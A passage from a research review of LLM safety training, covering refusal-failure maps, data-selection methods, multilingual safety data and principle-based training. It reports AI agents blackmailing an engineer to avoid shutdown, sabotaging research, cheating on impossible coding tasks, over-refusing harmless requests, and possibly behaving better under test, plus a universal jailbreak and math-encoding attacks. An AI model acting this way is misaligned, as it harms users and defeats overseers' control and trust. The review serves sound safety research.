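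Domains can also look alike because a model fails, or refuses, on almost every prompt. The 150-million-parameter models failed to refuse 78% of the time by the judge's count, and their failure rates varied only a third as much between prompts as those of the 1-billion-parameter models. Current models are more likely to refuse almost every prompt. If a model answers 0.3% of direct harmful requests, a thousand prompts will produce about three failures, too few to test any map. The test set then needs harder prompts, chosen so that compliance varies.

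A direction that seems to represent harm can instead reflect the surface form of the prompts. Chang and colleagues computed a harm direction for each of their 75 pretraining runs from the hidden state at the last token of the instruction. In 71 runs, that token alone explained 97% to 99% of the variation along the direction, probably because 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The directions from different runs had correlations of about 0.99, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a universal representation of harm. Comparing only prompts with the same last token lowered the correlation to 0.74. Matching the endings of harmful and harmless prompts would have avoided the problem.

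Probes can hide gaps too, because they may still detect harm in requests that the model has started to answer.

### Failures that no domain map explains

Some failures affect every topic at once. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a test by the research organization FAR.AI in which the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. Exploiting a single weakness raised compliance across every threat domain tested, to as much as 99.4%.

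When the model complies with nearly every request, a prompt's topic no longer helps predict the outcome. A topic map could have an excellent AUC on ordinary requests and still fail to predict this kind of failure. Adding more training examples on chemistry or fraud would probably do little to fix it, because the model already refuses direct requests on those topics. This failure is closer to the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described than to a gap in the training data.

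Such failures are harder to find in some models than in others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that FAR.AI had found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000 of effort. The cost of breaking the four models FAR.AI tested varied more than a hundredfold.

A developer can check for this kind of failure by comparing how much compliance varies between topics with how much it varies between conditions. Suppose a model answers 2% of ordinary harmful requests, but 55% to 65% on every topic under some other condition. The condition then explains almost all of the variation, and dividing the data more finely by topic won't help. The comparison works only for conditions the developer thought to test.

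## Choosing safety data by the model's own representations

Once a map predicts where a model will fail, a developer has to decide which examples to add. The developer needs a measure of how much of the input space the current data covers and a method for picking examples that increase that coverage. A few experiments suggest that picking examples by a model's internal features can work better than picking at random. There appears to be no published comparison with an equally large dataset balanced by human categories, so the case for using a map instead of a list of those categories is still incomplete.

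### A formula for coverage

To measure coverage, a developer first collects target inputs, which are harmful requests in all the topics, languages and formats that users might send. Each target input *x*ᵢ gets a weight *w*ᵢ, which is higher for common or dangerous kinds of request. Then

coverage = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if the hidden state of *x*ᵢ lies within a distance *δ* of the hidden state of at least one safety example, and 0 if it doesn't. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (2022), a paper on choosing which data to label, defines almost the same quantity, as the probability that an input falls within *δ* of a chosen example. Finding the best set of a given size is generally too hard to do exactly, so selection programs usually work greedily, adding whichever example covers the most new weight at each step. For this kind of problem, the greedy method always reaches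 at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

A developer should base the distance *δ* on the model's behavior, which can be done by sorting held-out harmful prompts by their distance from the nearest safety example and finding where compliance starts to rise. If the model answers 2% of prompts at distances below 5 and 25% at distances above 8, a *δ* of about 5 is sensible. A single value may not suit every domain. In the invented English and Swahili example, raw distances would make all the Swahili prompts look uncovered, even though refusal carried over to them from English. Coverage also depends on the target inputs. If they include no forms, coverage can be 100% even if the model freely answers harmful ones.

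### Moving 150 examples

Suppose a developer writes 200 safety examples for each of five topics: fraud, weapons, hate, malware and self-harm. The model's hidden states also fall into five clusters, but fraud and weapons questions share one cluster, and forms on any topic make up another. Only ten of the 1,000 examples are forms, and all ten are about fraud. Assume that *n* examples cover a share *n* / (*n* + 50) of their cluster, so each new example adds less coverage than the one before.

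| Cluster | Weight | Examples, equal per topic | Covered | Examples after the move | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and weapons questions | 30% | 390 | 89% | 240 | 83% |
| Hate | 15% | 200 | 80% | 200 | 80% |
| Malware | 15% | 200 | 80% | 200 | 80% |
| Self-harm | 20% | 200 | 80% | 200 | 80% |
| Forms on any topic | 20% | 10 | 17% | 160 | 76% |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 70% | 1,000 | 80% |

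Replacing 150 fraud and weapons questions with forms raises coverage from 70% to 80%. Keeping all 1,000 examples and adding 150 more questions, 30 per topic, would raise it only to 71%. Before the replacement, one more form adds about 36 times as much coverage as one more fraud or weapons question. Afterward, the two add nearly the same amount, so replacing many more questions would add little coverage.

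The developer probably has to write most of those forms, because selection can only choose from existing examples and a pool with ten forms can't supply 160.

### How the selection methods work

The simplest method spreads the selected examples across clusters. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, record the target model's last-layer hidden state at the last token of every candidate. They group these states using k-means, with one cluster for each example in the budget, then pick one example at random from each cluster. With 50,000 candidates and a budget of 1,000 examples, this gives 1,000 clusters averaging 50 candidates each.

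Picking examples at random from a cluster may not work best. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) clusters examples by their effect on training. In its experiments, which did not test safety, examples from the edge of a cluster usually worked better than random ones, and examples from the center usually worked worst.

Another method selects the safety examples most similar to known failures. A developer collects harmful prompts that the model answered, computes their hidden states, and ranks candidate safety examples by cosine similarity to them. Limiting the number of examples picked per failure keeps one common failure from filling the selection. This method directly targets known gaps, but it can't find gaps that testing missed.

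Gradient similarity compares what the model would learn from each example. The gradient of an example lists how the model's error on it would change with a small change in each parameter. If *g*ₜ is the average gradient for correct refusals of the known failures, and *g*꜀ is the gradient for a candidate, then a small training step of size *η* on the candidate changes the error on the failures by about

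−*η* (*g*꜀ · *g*ₜ)

If *g*ₜ = (3, 4), a candidate with gradient (2, 1) lowers the error by 10*η*, one with (4, −3) leaves it unchanged, and one with (−1, −1) raises it by 7*η*. As *GradAlign* (2026) describes, researchers often rank candidates by the cosine between the two gradients, which ignores their lengths.

A full gradient contains billions of numbers for each example, one per parameter, so researchers compress it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to training data, stores 64 numbers per layer, compared with the 1,024 an earlier form of compression would need. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that gradient methods are the most reliable when the training data differs greatly from the test data, as is usual with a coverage gap, but that they require far more computation than the alternatives. Data chosen using one model may also not suit another, since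 *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most influential examples in a harmful dataset differed from model to model.

Most of this work looks for training data that makes a model misbehave, not for the refusal examples that would help it most. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) comes closer by fitting a simple rule that predicts refusal from sparse autoencoder features, then estimating how each fine-tuning example would change that rule.

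### Selecting by an internal refusal score

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, choose examples in which a reasoning model seems about to refuse and then doesn't. They fit a probe to last-layer hidden states, using refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. The probe gives a refusal score between 0 and 1 at any token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score climbed while the model reasoned about a harmful request, stayed high, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff. For each training example, they compute

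misalignment score = refusal score on the plateau − refusal score just before the answer

and keep the examples with the highest scores. If the score is 0.9 on the plateau and 0.2 at the end, the example gets 0.7. If it stays at 0.1 throughout, the example gets 0. The method therefore skips requests that the model never recognized as harmful, which may be most of the requests in a poorly covered language or format. It suits models that recognize harm and answer anyway.

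They used it to pick 700 of 40,000 examples for training two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On direct harmful requests, the share of harmful responses fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%. On harder requests designed to get around safeguards, both models gave harmful responses 6.0% of the time after training on the 700 examples, compared with 2.0% and 1.0% after training on the full set.

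These are good results for 1.75% of the data, but Yin and colleagues didn't train a model on 700 random examples for comparison. Random examples might have done nearly as well, since small amounts of safety data often have a large effect. The sets they did compare against, chosen with keyword rules or a safety classifier, were much larger (about 21,600 and 5,600 examples), so comparing against them doesn't show what the refusal score added.

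### Coverage and difficulty on general tasks

The refusal score favors examples that the model handles worst, much like the difficulty scores used to choose data for other tasks. Pandia and colleagues found that such scores work poorly for choosing data to fine-tune language models. They tested five scores on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and three multiple-choice datasets. The scores included how little probability the model assigns to the correct answer and how much its confidence changes during training. Random selection was consistently competitive and often did best.

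Their explanation is that difficult examples come from a narrow part of the data. To check this, they clustered the data by hidden state and measured how much the mix of clusters in each selected set differed from the mix in the full set. Accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was larger, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90. Random selection always had the smallest difference, which would explain why it was hard to beat. On these datasets, picking one example per cluster did about as well as random selection.

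Spreading the picks helped more on Tülu 3, a much more varied collection. With 5% of the data, the cluster method scored 62.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61.2% for random selection and 62.2% for all the data. On a coding test, it did worse than random selection with 5% of the data (31.8% vs. 36.5%) but better with 25% (40.2% vs. 37.5%). Taking the most difficult example from each cluster worked no better than taking a random one.

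None of these tests measured refusal. The coverage measure also differs from the formula above, because it gives a selected set a higher score the more closely the set resembles the pool. If forms make up 1% of the pool, a selected set with 1% forms gets a perfect score, however many forms customers send. A developer looking for gaps has to weight the clusters by use or risk instead.

### Equal budgets on safety tests

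*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing safety examples at random with balancing them across the categories of a human taxonomy. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 harmless instructions plus 50 to 1,000 examples from a safety dataset of 2,483. A language model assigned the examples to harm categories from earlier work. For the balanced selection, the researchers drew equal numbers from each category, either from all the examples or only from those whose response refuses a harmful request. The table shows the average harm score of the fine-tuned model's responses, on a scale from 0 to 4. The score was 2.37 without any safety examples.

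| Safety examples | Random | Balanced by category | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Balancing by category helped a little at most sizes, lowering the score by up to 0.16 points. Restricting the examples to refusals lowered it further by about the same amount. Adding more data had a much larger effect, with an increase from 150 to 250 random examples lowering the score by 0.53 points. By 500 examples, the choice of method hardly mattered.

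Pham and colleagues also tried choosing the most typical examples in each category, meaning those closest to the category's average. This beat balanced random selection at 100 examples (1.52 versus 1.82, where lower is better) but did worse at 1,000 (0.60 versus 0.53). Typical examples may work well in a small set but become repetitive as the set grows. The team measured closeness with a separate text-embedding model, so no method in the study used the representations of the model being trained.

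The closest thing to a direct test of representation-based selection comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, a different team from the one that introduced feature activation coverage. They use sparse autoencoder features from Llama 3.1 8B. To decide which features concern safety, they compare how often each one is active in safety prompts and in general prompts:

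score = log(*p*ₛ / (1 − *p*ₛ)) − log(*p*₉ / (1 − *p*₉))

*p*ₛ is the share of safety prompts that activate the feature, and *p*₉ is the share of general prompts that do. A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general ones scores 3.0, while one active in 60% of safety prompts and 50% of general ones scores only 0.4, so rare but distinctive features rank highly. Every feature with a score above zero counts as a safety feature. The selection program then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. Dividing by length keeps it from favoring long prompts, which activate more features.

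Li and colleagues used five methods to pick sets of 1,200 examples from one safety dataset. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training on each set. The table shows the share of unsafe responses.

| How they chose the 1,200 examples | Plain harmful requests (S-Eval) | Jailbreaks (S-Eval) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0% | 24.3% | 13.1% |
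| Fewest safety features | 6.8% | 26.4% | 13.2% |
| K-means on text embeddings | 7.5% | 24.4% | 12.2% |
| Most new features | 9.3% | 16.9% | 10.9% |
| Most new features per word | 6.4% | 17.3% | 8.9% |

Selecting safety data by features per word cut the average unsafe rate by about a third compared with random selection at the same budget. K-means barely helped, but it used embeddings from a separate model, so this result is weak evidence about clustering the target model's own states.

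Coverage may not be the reason for the improvement. If it were, choosing examples to cover as few features as possible should have done clearly worse than random selection, but the two averages were almost the same. Counting features per word also favors short, blunt requests that combine several harms, which may be good training examples regardless of coverage. Comparing against a random sample with the same lengths would help separate the two explanations.

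The features can also come from a different model than the one being trained. Li and colleagues built a dataset partly with the same method, and training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on it gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than training on the larger datasets they compared. This fits the earlier finding that data selected using Llama features worked well for training a Qwen model.

*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) compared methods for selecting general fine-tuning data, with each method selecting the same number of tokens. The pool of about 300,000 examples included some safety data. A model trained on a random tenth of the pool refused 81.2% of harmful requests and 9.6% of harmless but sensitive ones. Selecting for variety in text embeddings changed these rates only slightly, to 82.3% and 10.4%. Selecting for quality raised them to 85.1% and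 14.4%, apparently because the selected examples contained refusals about 1.5 times as often as the pool did. Balancing topics within the quality-based selection removed only about a fifth of its overall effect on behavior, so a selected set can match the pool's topics and still change how often the model refuses.

Pham and colleagues compared random selection with a human taxonomy, and Li and colleagues compared random selection with internal features. Their results can't show whether the taxonomy or the internal features work better, because the models, data and tests all differ. A direct test would draw three sets of equal size from one pool: a random set, a set balanced by topic, language and format, and a set chosen to maximize coverage in the target model's hidden states. The sets should have similar prompt lengths and the same numbers of plain refusals and harmless examples, since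 each of these can affect the result on its own. With set sizes of 150, 500 and 1,500 examples and five random seeds, the test takes 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 training runs. The pool and the test prompts should both include some unusual formats that the human taxonomy doesn't name, because selection by hidden states should have an advantage on those.

### Data that resembles a later task

Nearest-neighbor selection may have a drawback when customers fine-tune the model afterward. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 models on general instructions plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose the safety examples for high similarity to a later task, for low similarity, or at random, using hidden states from a model without safety training to measure similarity. Then they fine-tuned each model on the later task and measured how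 often it gave harmful responses.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, harmful response rates were at first nearly the same with all three sets of 5,000, at 6.7% to 7.0%. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rates were 39.0% with similar safety data, 36.7% with random data and 35.7% with dissimilar data. The gap was larger in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the rates were 80.3%, 76.3% and 70.0%, in the same order. The rates differ in steps of a third of a percentage point, which implies about 300 test prompts, so a gap of one or two points reflects only a few prompts. Random data also did worst in some comparisons.

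This experiment measured how well refusal survives later training, not whether it extends to new kinds of input. A developer who adds safety examples written as office documents may cover harmful documents better, but may lose more of that protection when a customer fine-tunes the model on ordinary documents. Keeping the safety data varied and retesting after fine-tuning would reduce that risk. Before fine-tuning, the amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the task. With 1,000 examples instead of 5,000, the 7-billion-parameter model's initial rate was about 21.5%.

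### Unnecessary refusals and lost skills

Training a model on well-chosen refusals can still make it refuse too often. Li and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 2,400 safety examples, on 2,400 harmless requests that sound harmful, or on 1,200 of each.

| Training data | Unsafe responses | Refusals of harmless but sensitive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless examples only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
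| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

The mixture halved unnecessary refusals but lowered safety by about two percentage points. A developer could treat unnecessary refusals as a second coverage problem, with harmless target inputs and harmless training examples, and try to cover both harmful and harmless inputs in each domain.

The results also depend on how the developer identifies safety features. When a language model chose them by reading their descriptions, the Llama model's unsafe rate stayed about the same, but its unnecessary refusals rose from 27.7% to 39.1%. The difference on Qwen3.5-9B was smaller. The descriptions evidently missed some distinctions that helped the Llama model separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

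In the tests by Pham and colleagues, unnecessary refusals increased with the number of safety examples, while the gains in safety shrank. Their abstract reports a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more training data, but that reduction matches a run that added 100 safety examples to 20,000, an increase of 0.5%.

Effects on other skills were smaller. Fine-tuning an already safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mixed dataset lowered its MMLU score from 68.4% to 66.9% and its score on a school mathematics test from 85.7% to 83.8%. In the refusal-cliff experiment, training on all 40,000 examples lowered the two models' scores on a harder version of MMLU by 2.0 and 2.5 points, while training on the selected 700 lowered them by 1.0 and 0.7. Training on fewer examples may lower scores less regardless of how the developer chooses them.

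### Adding other languages

If a map shows that refusal carries over poorly from English to other languages, the obvious remedy is to train in those languages too. Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, tried this in a five-week project in January 2026. The project started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language, and with STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples with written reasoning. The table shows the average rate of safe responses across English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

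| Training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

English data alone accounted for more than half of the improvement on both tests. Translating the prompts added most of the rest, and translating the reasoning added only one or two points. The model trained on translated reasoning often did better than the English-only model even in English. Al Sahili doesn't say whether all the settings used the same amount of training, so some of the benefit may come from extra training. Al Sahili also doesn't report refusals of harmless requests. All five languages have much more text online than Tajik or Twi.

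Multilingual safety data can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three smaller models to reproduce its answers, a method called distillation. They then tested the models on MultiJail, which includes some languages missing from the training data.

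| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after training on all answers | Unsafe after training on simple refusals | Mathematics score: before, all answers, simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4%, 62.6%, 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6%, 53.0%, 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1%, 87.5%, 87.7% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up across random seeds, but the one for Llama was not statistically significant. Qwen's unsafe rate rose more in low-resource languages (from 8.0% to 14.1%) than in high-resource languages other than English (from 2.7% to 4.4%). In Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data, Qwen gave fewer garbled or irrelevant answers and more unsafe ones. Learning to write more fluently in a language can therefore expose a safety gap that poor comprehension had hidden. Llama, however, became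 slightly safer in Swahili and Javanese.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to o1-mini's more nuanced answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. A language model classified about a third of the answers as nuanced. When the team trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started, and Gemma's rise in unsafe responses shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 points. Removing the nuanced answers also made the dataset smaller, so a random set of the same size would have been a useful control. The loss in mathematics remained in all three models.

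This result fits the advantage that Pham and colleagues found for plain refusals. It is also consistent with the benefit of training on harmless requests that sound harmful. Those requests teach the model when to help, whereas the nuanced answers were examples of engaging with requests that were meant to be harmful. For a new language, a reasonable first batch would be plain refusals of harmful requests and full answers to similar-sounding harmless ones, all checked by native speakers. Testing neighboring languages and mathematics before adding more data would show whether the batch had caused either kind of damage.

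## Training on principles instead of one domain at a time

Filling gaps in safety training one domain at a time could go on indefinitely, because developers keep adding languages, tools and kinds of output. The main alternative is to teach a model something it can apply anywhere, such as a written policy, the reasons behind the policy, or a trait like honesty. In several 2026 experiments, such training improved behavior in situations far from the training data. But most of the tests concerned honesty and agents' conduct rather than refusal in different languages and formats. In one experiment, the effect also weakened as the tests became less similar to the training documents.

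### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to think through its safety policies before answering. The method has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Have the model reason about and answer safety prompts with the policy text for each prompt's category in view, and use a reward model that has the policy to filter out poor examples.
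3. Fine-tune the model on the remaining examples without the policy text, as in the safe-completion training described earlier.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the same reward model scores the answers against the policy.

Earlier methods also used written policies, but only to judge answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the rules directly but, like safe-completion training, still depends on a taxonomy written by humans.

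This should help with unfamiliar formats because the model's reasoning can turn an unusual request into an ordinary one, which the model already knows how to refuse. In OpenAI's main example, the model o1 receives an encoded request for help hiding payments from the police, decodes it in its reasoning, compares it with the policy and refuses. Asking small models to decode rewritten requests before answering raised their refusal rates in much the same way.

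OpenAI reported strong generalization to safety scenarios unlike the training data. The announcement doesn't specify how much encoded or non-English text that data contained, so the example alone can't show that refusal generalized. An ablation that repeats the training without encoded or non-English examples would test this directly. If the resulting model refuses such requests as often as the full model does, those domains didn't need their own data.

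Work outside OpenAI suggests that generalization is only partial. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found o1 relatively safe but still vulnerable to attacks that encode requests as mathematics. For languages, Al Sahili's small project, whose safety examples included written reasoning, comes closest to an ablation. The averages for its English-only training include English itself, so they may overstate the improvement in the other four languages. Al Sahili suggests that a model trained to reason about safety in English has trouble doing so when it reasons in the user's language.

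Zhang and colleagues found that copying the answers of a model trained this way isn't enough. They trained their models on answers from o1-mini, another o-series model, without the policy or reasoning that produced them.

In the original results, which are now dated, o1 refused more jailbreaks than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests, but it differed from those models in much more than its safety training. The blogger thezvi also pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed the test jailbreaks for models without this training. The post's broader objection is that the method helps a model apply fixed rules but can't make up for bad rules or the wrong aims.

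### Rewarding good traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded general traits instead of compliance with a policy. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, and criteria for grading each one. In one conversation, a user wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids a risky software update to the whole fleet, or limits the update to a few robots and plans how to undo it.

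The researchers gave two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning, but replaced 5% of one copy's usual data with these conversations. That copy did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The difference was statistically significant on 30 of the tests where it did better and three where it did worse.

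Another copy, trained only on conversations about health to test transfer between domains, beat the ordinary copy on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the other direction, a copy trained on traits without any health or science conversations improved on health tests.

The reward mattered more than the subject matter, so covering the right inputs would have achieved little by itself. When the team kept the 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. When the team rewarded the traits instead, the model improved significantly on seven.

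Increased caution explains some but not all of the gains. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. On prompts that neither copy refused, the trait-trained copy still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

The gains were smaller on prompts from real use. Scores rose by an average of 3.6 points on the 16 of 53 tests that used data from ChatGPT traffic or similar sources, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The real-use tests may have had less room for improvement, or the model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. The trait-trained copy also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark, so it may have been a better model in general. The error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, which is a limitation because otherwise similar runs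 can differ a lot.

### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

Anthropic adopted a similar approach after finding a gap in what its safety training covered. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models, working as agents, sometimes blackmailed an engineer when they were about to be shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think a model in a situation its safety training doesn't cover falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, including from science fiction.

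They first tried the obvious fix of training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests. The table shows how often it then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar situations, acting well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, acting well and explaining why | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
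| The same, in a larger set | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

To get the explanations, they told the model to think carefully about ethics and transparency while it wrote the training answers, then removed that instruction before training. Deliberative alignment uses the same method with policy text.

The advice data is the most interesting case for coverage because it worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, even though in the advice chats the user faces the dilemma and the model uses no tools. The quality of the answers was crucial. A model reviewed each answer against the relevant part of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's document describing the character it wants Claude to have) and then rewrote the answer. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

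Training on near-copies of a test can also hide gaps in a model's safety training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations very similar to those in a blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

Not all of Anthropic's successful changes involved principles. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues left the users' harmful requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. The model then improved slightly but significantly faster on the agent tests. These additions extended the training to more formats without adding new harm topics.

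### Model spec midtraining

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use it to teach a model its spec, a document describing how the model should behave and why. They train the model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec, then fine-tune it on ordinary chats in which an assistant follows the spec.

A toy experiment shows why the documents might matter. The team fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model on identical chats in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while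 the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The chats fit both explanations, so the documents determined how each copy generalized.

The team then wrote a spec about accepting replacement and not justifying harmful means by good ends. They fine-tuned the models only on single-exchange chats, then tested them as company email agents that find out they may be replaced. The table shows how often the agents took harmful actions.

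| Model | Before | Chats with written reasoning | Spec documents, then chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column shows results for a partial replication of deliberative alignment that uses its supervised stage but not its reinforcement learning. This training transferred from chats to agent tasks fairly well in Qwen3 and poorly in Qwen2.5. Training on the documents or the chats alone was much less effective than training on both.

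Midtraining on the documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed. Qwen2.5 reached comparable results with about 40 times less data, and Qwen3 with about 10 times less when the chats included reasoning and 60 times less when they didn't. Given the largest amounts of chat data with reasoning, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents, and both versions scored so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish them.

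Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more of them. They expanded a five-rule spec in two ways, either explaining the values behind each rule or adding many detailed subrules, and kept both versions the same length. Both improved behavior, but the explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety policy to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% with the plain rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and zero with explanations. This gives some support to the worry about relying on rules alone, although more detailed rules clearly helped too.

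### Where midtraining did not carry over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing AI systems that choose well in difficult situations, the second on the same number of documents about systems that choose badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

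On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. In more realistic chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with no extra documents. In agent tests, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

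On one chat benchmark, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document might make alignment more prominent to the model. If so, the chat improvement didn't come from the good examples.

This doesn't contradict the results from Li and colleagues, because OpenAI left out the fine-tuning stage that would have taught the model to act on what it had read. Spec documents also had much less effect without that stage. The results from Kutasov and colleagues are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehavior with only 14 million tokens of fictional stories, followed by general chat training, so the amount of text probably doesn't fully explain the difference. In a separate experiment, they found that the benefits of documents about the constitution lasted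 through reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. The effects of midtraining may last only if later training rewards the model for using what it learned.

### A general character and its limits

Supporters of these methods think training can select a character. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional AI systems. Later training makes one of them, the assistant, more likely to appear and shapes its traits. If an example of honest medical advice makes an honest assistant more likely, the model should also become more honest about code. Much of the support for this idea comes from the reverse case, called emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues recount that models trained only to write insecure code began to deceive users and give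 harmful advice on other subjects.

There are also reasons to shape this character early. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behavior, while behavior learned in pretraining is much more durable. It cites evidence that fine-tuning to repair emergent misalignment failed outside chat-like settings.

In deliberative alignment, the model learns a habit of working out what a request means and comparing it with a policy, rather than learning a character. That habit should carry over to any input the model can understand, provided that its answer follows its reasoning. But the vision model described earlier often returned locations even when its reasoning favored refusal.

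A character trained on general principles might still apply only in some situations. A model can represent honesty in general, but it can also distinguish honesty in chats from honesty when nobody is checking. Training examples that fit both general honesty and honesty only in chats don't determine which one the model learns. The cheese experiment demonstrates this problem on a small scale.

Kutasov and colleagues found what looks like such a boundary. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The trained character evidently didn't cover all of the model's behavior. On a map, the name an operator gives the assistant could separate two domains even if the requests are identical.

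Model scores suggest that a shared character explains only part of alignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107, and the strongest common factor explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance. The tests therefore share some structure, but a model's honesty score only weakly predicts its score on most other tests. Noise in the tests could have lowered these correlations.

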